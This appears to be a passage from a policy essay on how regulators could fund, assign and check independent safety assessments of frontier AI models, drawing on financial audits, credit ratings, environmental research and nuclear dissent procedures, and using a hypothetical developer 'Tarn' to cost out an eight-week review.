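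The random assignment, central payment, higher fee and repeat measurements all began together, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the audits. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but auditors may have improved in the second year because they had learned that the checks were real. Separating the effects would have required several more groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes.

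The parts of the Gujarat system are also likely to depend on one another. In the invented example, Calder gains $1.5 million by hiding a problem. If the regulator repeats one assessment in five and always catches a false report, the penalty has to exceed $7.5 million to make hiding the problem unprofitable. If the regulator also assigns the work at random, Calder gains nothing from pleasing Tarn, and a much smaller penalty is enough. But random assignment without repeat tests would let Calder collect its fee for doing almost nothing. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part of the system shouldn't expect the same result.

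### Company auditors and credit ratings

The United States chose a different remedy for financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, but each company still pays its own auditor.

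The inspections seem to help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of these auditors were in countries whose governments blocked American inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and doubts about its survival.

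However, they have not made audits reliably good. The board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the board picks many audits that look risky, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. KPMG, a large audit firm, hired people from the board who passed on secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that repeats some of its assessors' tests will need to keep secret which tests it picks, including from staff who are seeking jobs elsewhere.

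Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence that it matters who pays the assessor. Investors once paid for bond ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's.

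After many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to rate each new mortgage security. The final law replaced the board with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission published the study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never adopted an assignment system, so there is no record to show whether assignment would have improved ratings. The episode shows how easily such a reform can fail, since the companies that would lose their choice of assessor have a strong reason to oppose it.

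### An institute with two opposed sponsors

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has taken money from interested parties since 1980 without letting any one of them control it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle manufacturers split its core costs equally. The agency regulates exhaust and the manufacturers have to pay for cleaner engines, so the sponsors want different answers. A committee of independent scientists chooses the research, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes its own commentary.

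HEI's hardest test was its reanalysis of the Six Cities study. Researchers at Harvard had followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other factors. The EPA relied partly on this result when it set limits for fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard team had promised its subjects confidentiality, so it agreed to let HEI organise a reanalysis instead.

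A team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculations. It then analysed the data in many other ways, including some that critics had suggested. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as the original figure. It also found that the risk was greater among people with less education, and in a second study it linked deaths to sulphur dioxide as well as particles. Industry did not welcome the main result, but vehicle makers had helped pay for the institute that organised the check, which made the check harder to dismiss as the EPA's own work.

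Not everyone accepted the reanalysis, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the same raw data. The reanalysis was also slow: it was finished about three years after the dispute over the 1997 limits. A similar institute for AI could re-examine a disputed study of how much models help criminals, but it would be too slow to judge Tarn 3 before release.

### Who could pay for AI assessments

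Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having developers pay for their own audits, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. They consider having insurers or regulators pay especially promising. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain if insurers took a larger part in auditing.

| Who pays | Advantage | Remaining problem |
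|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover | They have little stake in losses above the policy limit |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product is safe for them | They may care little about harm to anyone else |
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer can't reward a favourable report | The regulator may have its own preferred answer |
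| A levy run by an industry body | The whole industry shares the cost | The body's members may all want mild reports |
| Charitable donors | The assessor doesn't need the developer's money | Donors may prefer groups that share their fears |

The insurer has good reason to check that Tarn 3 won't leak customers' records, but it may have much less reason to check for catastrophic risks, because its policy limits what it pays. If the policy pays at most $1 billion and the worst accident would cost $100 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss.

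Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money. Pooling would stop Tarn from withholding a particular assessor's fee, but the Forum depends on the companies whose models the assessors would test. HEI's example suggests a better version, in which a government supplies half of the money and independent scientists decide how to spend it.

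Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. A levy that raised the same amount from six large developers would cost each £11 million a year.

Assessors also need computing power and access to models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They counted credits from a technology company as only partial control, since the company can withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or models they needed were at most partly independent. A regulator's pool should therefore pay for computing power and guarantee it until the assessor has finished.

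### Adapting random assignment to AI

Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same kind of measurement, whereas AI has few assessors, and they specialise. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Apollo Research focuses on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A purely random draw could therefore pick a firm without the right expertise. The regulator could instead keep a list of qualified firms for each subject and draw at random from those without a conflict. If only three firms can test Tarn 3's hacking skills, all three will soon have assessed Tarn, but it still won't be able to reward the most lenient one with more work.

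Repeat tests are also harder to interpret for AI models than for chimneys. When an engineer in Gujarat got a much higher reading than the auditor from the same chimney, the auditor had to explain the difference. But two AI testers can honestly disagree because they used different tools, as may have happened when the UK institute and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra. The regulator should therefore have the second team repeat the first team's recorded attacks on the same version of the model before adding its own.

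Suppose Calder reports that none of 30 attacks got past Tarn's filters, but a second team repeats the attacks and six succeed. If the attacks were equally likely to succeed both times, all six successes would fall in the second batch only about 1% of the time. That justifies demanding Calder's logs but not punishing Calder immediately, because a regulator that checks hundreds of reports will see a few coincidences this large.

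An accuracy bonus needs similar care. Paying Calder for each problem it finds would replace a bias towards Tarn with a bias against Tarn. Gujarat's auditors earned their bonus when their readings matched the repeat measurements, whether those were high or low.

### Standards for assessors

In December 2025 several assessors, including METR, RAND and Transluce, formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, which Adan and colleagues summarise as access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. The assessor should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally see its inner workings. It also needs enough time and computing power to follow up unexpected results, and control over what it tests, how it tests and how it presents the findings.

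AEF-1 gives a regulator useful questions to ask about any report on Tarn 3, such as who decided what to test, how many days the assessor had, and whether Tarn could change the text. But an assessor could meet all four conditions and still be the firm that Tarn expected to be most lenient. Assessors also wrote the standard, and it would help them in negotiations with developers. That is a good reason for someone else to decide whether a particular evaluation complied, though not a reason to reject the standard.

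A cap on the share of income an assessor can earn from any one client would limit its financial dependence more directly. The international ethics code for accountants applies special rules when one listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees. After two consecutive years, an outside accountant must review the audit, and after five the firm must normally resign. If Tarn pays Calder $1 million a year, Calder would need a total income of at least $6.7 million to meet a 15% cap.

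For frontier AI, that threshold may be too low. An assessor that worked only for six developers and earned the same from each would get 16.7% of its income from each one. It would have to find other clients or stop specialising. A strict cap could therefore push the work towards large accounting and consulting firms. These firms have more clients, but they often have less experience of testing models and may sell the developer other services. Setting a higher cap for small specialists and publishing each client's share of their income seems more sensible for now.

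### The White House accord

American developers are about to hire outside auditors without any of these rules. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

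The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The White House said they would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the pledges remained voluntary and that no date had been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract on 31 December. The standards that the auditor might use to judge the company's controls are not due until a month later.

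The accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), so each company can choose its own. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before starting. Desai would also question the objectivity of a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing, much as Congress did after Enron.

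Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN likewise calls for rules for auditors in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), and acknowledges that they would protect careful firms from cheaper rivals. These interests matter little to the criticism, because anyone can check whether the accord defines independence. They would matter more if the government asked the same firms which credentials to require.

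A definition is already needed in practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', and that Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Even if that business did excellent work, people would reasonably ask whether it could audit Anthropic independently when Anthropic had helped create it. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could end up choosing both their auditors and the standards they are audited against.

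### Legal requirements

Some governments have gone further than the accord, though few of their rules yet require developers to get an audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe the American laws and bills in the table.

| Measure | What it does | Does it require developers to have an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Sets up annual independent audits of large frontier developers for catastrophic risk | Yes, from 2028 |
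| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate organisations that are fit to verify AI systems | No |
| California AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Lets the state choose up to five organisations for a pilot | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Would have organisations licensed through the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months | Yes, if Congress passes it |

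Illinois has the strongest state law, which guarantees an annual audit, but Calder's problem remains if Tarn can choose a different auditor the next year. California will check assessors' expertise and independence before designating them, but developers don't have to use them. A state that required audits by designated assessors would at least stop developers from meeting their duty with a firm that is unqualified or not independent. The federal bill would control who gets a licence, but it would give that task to a department that also promotes American AI.

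In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but the requirement to use independent evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice. Developers who comply with the code are presumed to meet the act's requirements. Their safety reports must document external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Brundage and colleagues note that many developers had signed the code by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

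The code also has an exception for developers that can't find a qualified assessor. This is reasonable while there are so few, but a developer that decides for itself who is qualified could use the exception to avoid a strict assessor. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body independent of industry that would approve outside evaluators, review them periodically and audit their methods. If that body also published a list of approved assessors and their availability, the Commission could check a developer's claim that it had found nobody.

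## Combining the methods for a decision on a new model

No single procedure can handle every claim about Tarn 3, so the regulator has to combine several. The table compares the options. An asterisk marks an entry based on a recorded case, trial or survey, and the other entries are estimates or judgments.

| Procedure | Time | Cost | People needed without conflicts | Access needed | Claims it suits | Main way of failing |
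|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral panel for one dispute | 4 months to 3 years* | $76,000 to $2.1 million* | 4* | Existing research* | Questions with a large literature | Too little to review |
| Standing panel | 4 months for a first report* | Unknown | Up to 60* | Published research* | Background, past incidents | Findings go out of date |
| Adversarial hearing | 3 days, then 8 months to decide* | Perhaps $1 million | 3 judges* | Both sides' test records | Two or three technical disputes | The better-prepared side looks right |
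| Joint session of opposing experts | A day or two, plus weeks of preparation | $20,000 to $100,000 | 1 chair | Whatever each expert has seen | Locating a disagreement | The more confident expert dominates* |
| Adversarial collaboration | 8 weeks* | $100,000 to $300,000 | 1 or 2 arbiters | Whatever each side has seen | Designing a test both sides accept | Neither side changes its mind* |
| Expert elicitation | 3 months for three rounds* | $50,000 to $200,000 | A mix of backgrounds | A summary of the tests | Future harm | Everyone makes the same error* |
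| Outside testing | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | A team of about 6 | Unfiltered model, full logs | Capabilities and safeguards | The developer withholds something |

Many of the recorded entries come from medicine and the courts, so they are only a rough guide to AI. There is no column for accuracy because hardly anyone has measured it. Much of the delay in the slower entries came from finding people, fitting the work around their other jobs and writing up the results. A regulator can shorten all of that by preparing in advance and paying people to work full-time.

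### People and budget

Suppose Tarn's regulator has eight weeks and combines most of these methods. Three judges rule on the factual claims: a computer security specialist, a statistician and a safety engineer. None of them has worked for a developer or taken a position on Tarn's filters. Everyone else supplies evidence or runs the process but has no vote.

| Role | People | Days each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
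| Judges | 3 | 40 | $240,000 |
| Neutral chair for the joint statement and hearing | 1 | 25 | $50,000 |
| Machine-learning adviser | 1 | 20 | $40,000 |
| Security testers hired to argue against release | 3 | 25 | $150,000 |
| Tarn's engineers | 3 | 25 | Tarn pays |
| Outside testers | 6 | 30 | $360,000 |
| Forecasters | 12 | 4 | $96,000 |
| Regulator's staff | 4 | 40 | $128,000 |
| Computing | | | $160,000 |
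| Secure room, travel and legal advice | | | $100,000 |
| Contingency (25%) | | | $331,000 |
| **Total** | **33** | | **$1,655,000** |

The budget is based on daily rates of $2,000 for outside experts and $800 for the regulator's staff. It also includes 160 computing runs at $1,000 each: 20 on Tarn 3, 20 on each of five rival models, and 40 attacks on the filters. Pay is the biggest uncertainty. If good people cost twice as much, the total rises to about $2.8 million.

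### The timetable

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator shows both sides the questions, picks the judges, draws the testers by lot from a list of qualified teams and rechecks everyone's interests. Tarn hands over the unfiltered model and its full test logs. |
| 2 | Tarn's safeguards engineer and the leading critic write down their estimates separately, then sign a joint statement of where they disagree. The testers begin repeating Tarn's break-in runs. |
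| 3 | The testers finish those runs and try the same test on rival models. |
| 4 | The testers make the 40 attacks that the joint statement calls for. |
| 5 | The testers make 40 more attacks if the result was unclear. The forecasters read the results and give their first estimates. |
| 6 | The forecasters revise their estimates. The judges hold a three-day hearing on the claims still in dispute. |
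| 7 | The judges send both sides a draft, and each side has three working days to point out errors. |
| 8 | The judges publish their finding on Monday. The official in charge publishes a decision, with reasons, by Friday. |

The forecasters wait until week 5 because an estimate of next year's damage should account for how often the filters failed. The week 7 draft is meant to catch mistakes like the aspartame Board's error about the rats' ages.

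### Three claims and what happens to them

Testing can settle the dispute over the filters. Tarn's engineer thinks 2% of attacks split across several accounts would succeed, and the critic thinks 20% would. Suppose three of the first 40 attempts succeed, which the joint statement treats as unclear, and then four of the next 40 do. The total is seven out of 80, or about 9%. If the engineer were right, the chance of seven or more successes would be about 0.1%, and if the critic were right, the chance of seven or fewer would be about 0.5%. The judges therefore reject both estimates and put the rate between 4% and 17%.

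The claim about damage remains unresolved. The forecasters' median estimate is a 60% chance that releasing Tarn 3 will add no more than $50 million to the year's losses, but their estimates range from 25% to 85%. The forecasters at the low end expect the release to attract many new criminal groups, a prediction that nobody can test in eight weeks. The judges therefore report the median, the range and the reason for the disagreement.

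The official decides whether a $50 million loss is acceptable. The forecasts imply a 40% chance of a larger loss, so Tarn 3 could be released if wrongly releasing it were as bad as wrongly withholding it. But the official says publicly that wrongly releasing it would be three times as bad. That lowers the threshold for holding it back from a 50% chance of such a loss to 25%, so the official limits Tarn 3 to vetted business customers for 90 days.

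### Writing the finding

An overall label such as "moderate risk" would hide all of these differences, so each claim needs its own entry. The entry for the split attacks might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Attackers who split their requests across ordinary accounts can get Tarn 3 to break into the test network in 4% to 17% of attempts. |
| Confidence | 90%. The statistics alone would allow 95%, but the testers' methods may not be typical of criminals'. |
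| What would change it | A repeat of the test with accounts at least six months old. |
| Vote | Two to one. The safety engineer dissents: the testers opened all their accounts in one week, which made them easy for the filters to link, so the true rate could be above 20%. |
| Interests | The statistician's pension fund holds shares in a company that has invested in Tarn. |
| Expires | After 90 days, or as soon as Tarn changes the filters. |

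The dissent is useful even if it is wrong, because it identifies a specific weakness that another team can check. The judge signs it, so readers can look up that judge's interests too.

An expiry date prevents Tarn from quoting an old finding about a model it has since changed. It also prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent just because nobody reviewed it. Under international health rules, temporary emergency recommendations similarly lapse after three months unless the World Health Organization (WHO) renews them. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* records that the organisation issued recommendations on 19 August 2024, updated them three times and ended the emergency in September 2025.

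### A working procedure for dissent

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (NRC, 2023), an employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, normally of three people, reviews it. If the dissenter supplies a list of candidates, one member comes from that list, and as far as possible no member helped form the disputed position. Before starting its review, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and seeks the dissenter's agreement to it, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker argument than the one the dissenter made.

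The panel's report doesn't bind the senior official who decides, but that official must explain the decision in writing. Employees can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and may publish it. One published file, NRC (2010), includes the official's one-page statement of views on an appeal.

Reviewers are not allowed to consider the dissenter's possible motives. This rule is sensible when they can check the technical argument themselves, but it would be a bad one for testimony that nobody can check, such as a Tarn engineer's memory of an unrecorded test.

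Management can still influence who the reviewers are. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* complains that in a dispute over backup generators at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, managers chose three panel members, only one of them from the dissenter's list. A majority of the panel sided with management. The majority may have been right, and the panel also made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the case. But an AI regulator could avoid this complaint by letting the dissenter name one reviewer and the official name another, then drawing the third at random from a list of cleared experts.

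The commission used to allow 135 working days to review a dissent, and sometimes took longer. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks each dissent by its importance to safety and assigns reviewers to the work full time. In two trials of a related process for draft decisions, reviews averaged 7.5 working days. These results show that such reviews can be fast, but not that they are as thorough as before.

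For Tarn 3, the testers and the regulator's staff should have the same right to dissent as the judges, since they may notice problems that the judges miss. A dissent filed in week 7 would go into the published finding without delaying the decision. The three reviewers could examine any serious point in it during the 90 days that the finding remained valid.

### Making the official answer

A good finding is of little use if the official can ignore it. American law already addresses this problem for nuclear weapons sites, where the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the secretary of energy on safety. Section 2286d in title 42 of the U.S. Code (2017) requires the secretary to state in writing whether he or she accepts or rejects the board's recommendations, in whole or in part, and what the department will do. According to the DNFSB, the response is due within 45 days after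 the recommendation is published. The same section (2016) also requires the secretary to publish the response and give the public 30 days to comment.

The secretary can still reject the board's recommendation. The board must then reaffirm or revise it, and the secretary must make a final decision and give reasons. Department of Energy (2021) is one such decision, on a 2020 recommendation about nuclear safety rules. The duty to respond therefore doesn't give the experts a veto, but it creates a record that courts, legislators and journalists can use.

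The EU's rules are weaker on this point. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, two weeks to handle an alert from the scientific panel. But it doesn't require the office to publish its reasons if it decides to do nothing, even though issuing an alert takes a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members.

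Tarn's regulator can't wait 45 days for an answer. Five working days should be enough for an official who has followed the case from the start. The reply should address each claim in the finding, so that the official can't accept the reassuring ones and ignore the rest.

### Is eight weeks too slow?

The US government asks developers for less time. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The White House finalised the scheme's hacking tests in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But it still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so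 outsiders couldn't judge whether 30 days is enough.

Much of the review can overlap with Tarn's own testing. If Tarn would have spent five of the eight weeks on its own checks, the review delays the release by only three weeks. The regulator should also save the full procedure for models with important new capabilities. Four full reviews a year would take 32 weeks for one developer alone. For a minor update, the testers could probably repeat the decisive tests in two weeks.

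That doesn't help when a model already on the market is dangerous, as officials believed Fable 5 was. The regulator would then have to impose a temporary restriction on weaker evidence and use the eight weeks to find out whether it was justified. The restriction should end when the review does, unless the official renews it in writing.

### Using the procedure to cause delay

A rival that wants to hold up Tarn 3 could keep asking for more tests. If its model is already on sale, Tarn could also stall by handing over its logs late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) makes the related argument that the nuclear regulator should hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

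The regulator can limit the hearing to three disputed claims and require anyone who requests a test to say what result would change their mind. The judges could extend the deadline once, by no more than two weeks. The EU's two-week limit doesn't start until the AI Office has a complete alert, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. That is reasonable when information is missing, but an office could keep asking in order to delay. Allowing only one pause for more information would prevent this.

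If the model automatically goes on sale when time runs out, Tarn gains by stalling, and its opponents gain by stalling if the model automatically stays off the market. The regulator should announce in advance that an unresolved claim will count against whichever side caused the delay. If neither side caused it, the official's published rule for inconclusive evidence should apply.

### Judges who defer to insiders

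The hardest problem is that the judges may believe whoever seems to know the most, which will usually be Tarn's engineers. Outcomes in American courts have usually matched the advice of court-appointed experts, and a judge new to AI could easily come to depend on an insider.

The regulator can at least make deference visible. Each judge should write down an estimate before the first briefing and after every later one, and draw lots for which side to hear first. Suppose all three judges put the success rate of split attacks at 15% before Tarn's briefing and 5% afterwards, although they have seen no new results. The chair should then ask what changed their minds. A good answer is a specific fact about the filters, which the testers can check. It isn't enough for the judges to say that Tarn knows the system better than they do.

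Every few cases, the regulator could also give a second group of judges the same written file without letting them meet the insiders. This would cost about $240,000 at the rates assumed here. If the second group regularly judged the danger to be greater, the insiders' briefings would probably be the reason, but the regulator would still have to find out which group was right.

### The roster that makes eight weeks possible

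None of this can start on time if the regulator still has to find judges in week 1. The European Commission took almost a year to fill the EU panel, from its call for experts on 16 June 2025 to its announcement of the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can now move much faster, because it has published the members' interests and can assign one lead expert and two others to each task. Qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list.

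The WHO's emergency committees, drawn from its *IHR Expert Roster* and other advisory panels, show how quickly a roster can work. The mpox committee first met on 14 August 2024, and the director-general declared an emergency the same day. The committee advises the director-general, who makes the decision (WHO, 2023). A review of Tarn 3 would take longer because it would require new tests of a secret product, which the mpox committee didn't need.

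If the regulator needs one judge from each of three fields, a sensible minimum for the roster is thirty people, ten from each field. Suppose a third of them have a tie to Tarn or a competitor, and half of the rest can't set aside eight weeks at short notice. Each person then has a one-in-three chance of being usable. With five candidates in each field, the chance of filling all three places is about 65%, and with ten it is about 95%. This assumes that the candidates' conflicts are independent, which they won't be if one company employs many of them. An annual retainer of $5,000 for each of the thirty would cost $150,000.

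The conflict-of-interest rules need more detail than the EU's. The EU regulation bars panel members from being employed by a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. But it doesn't mention shares, which members would only have to declare. The regulator should ask members directly about shares and check their answers again when a case begins.

It also needs a list of approved testers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. But they depend on government agencies, so they would be less convincing when the government has taken a side. Tarn's duties should also be in place, including eight weeks' notice of a release and an agreed form of confidentiality contract.

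### When money is short

A small country can't count on getting access to a new model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that even Britain's AI Security Institute might not receive the companies' latest models, but by December the institute had published tests of two OpenAI models. National authorities in the EU can request help from the scientific panel. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and if it agrees, the Commission assigns three experts. Countries elsewhere could share a roster of experts with their neighbours.

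They can also build on a larger regulator's published finding, after checking that it covers the same version of the model and the same filters. A country whose language is rare online should repeat some of the attacks in that language, because filters may work less well there. These tests need only ordinary accounts and either the developer's permission or legal protection for researchers.

A much cheaper version of the procedure would keep the joint statement and the forecasts but drop the new tests. It would cost $70,000 at $2,000 per person per day: 15 days for a neutral chair, five days for each of two opposing experts and two days for each of five forecasters. The finding would have to include a clear statement that its conclusions about the model's abilities depend on other people's tests.

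A court could start with one neutral expert. The Christian Science Monitor's *When trial judges need a science teacher* describes a pilot project in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science helped judges find one by giving them the names of qualified scientists willing to serve. A scientific society could do the same for AI, as long as it first checked the candidates for conflicts of interest.

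An informal technical adviser, who doesn't testify, is cheaper than an expert witness but riskier. In *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, Hess (2001) warned that no federal rule governed judges' use of such advisers and that appeal courts rarely interfered with their appointment. A judge who uses one in an AI case should get the advice in writing and let both sides respond to it before ruling.
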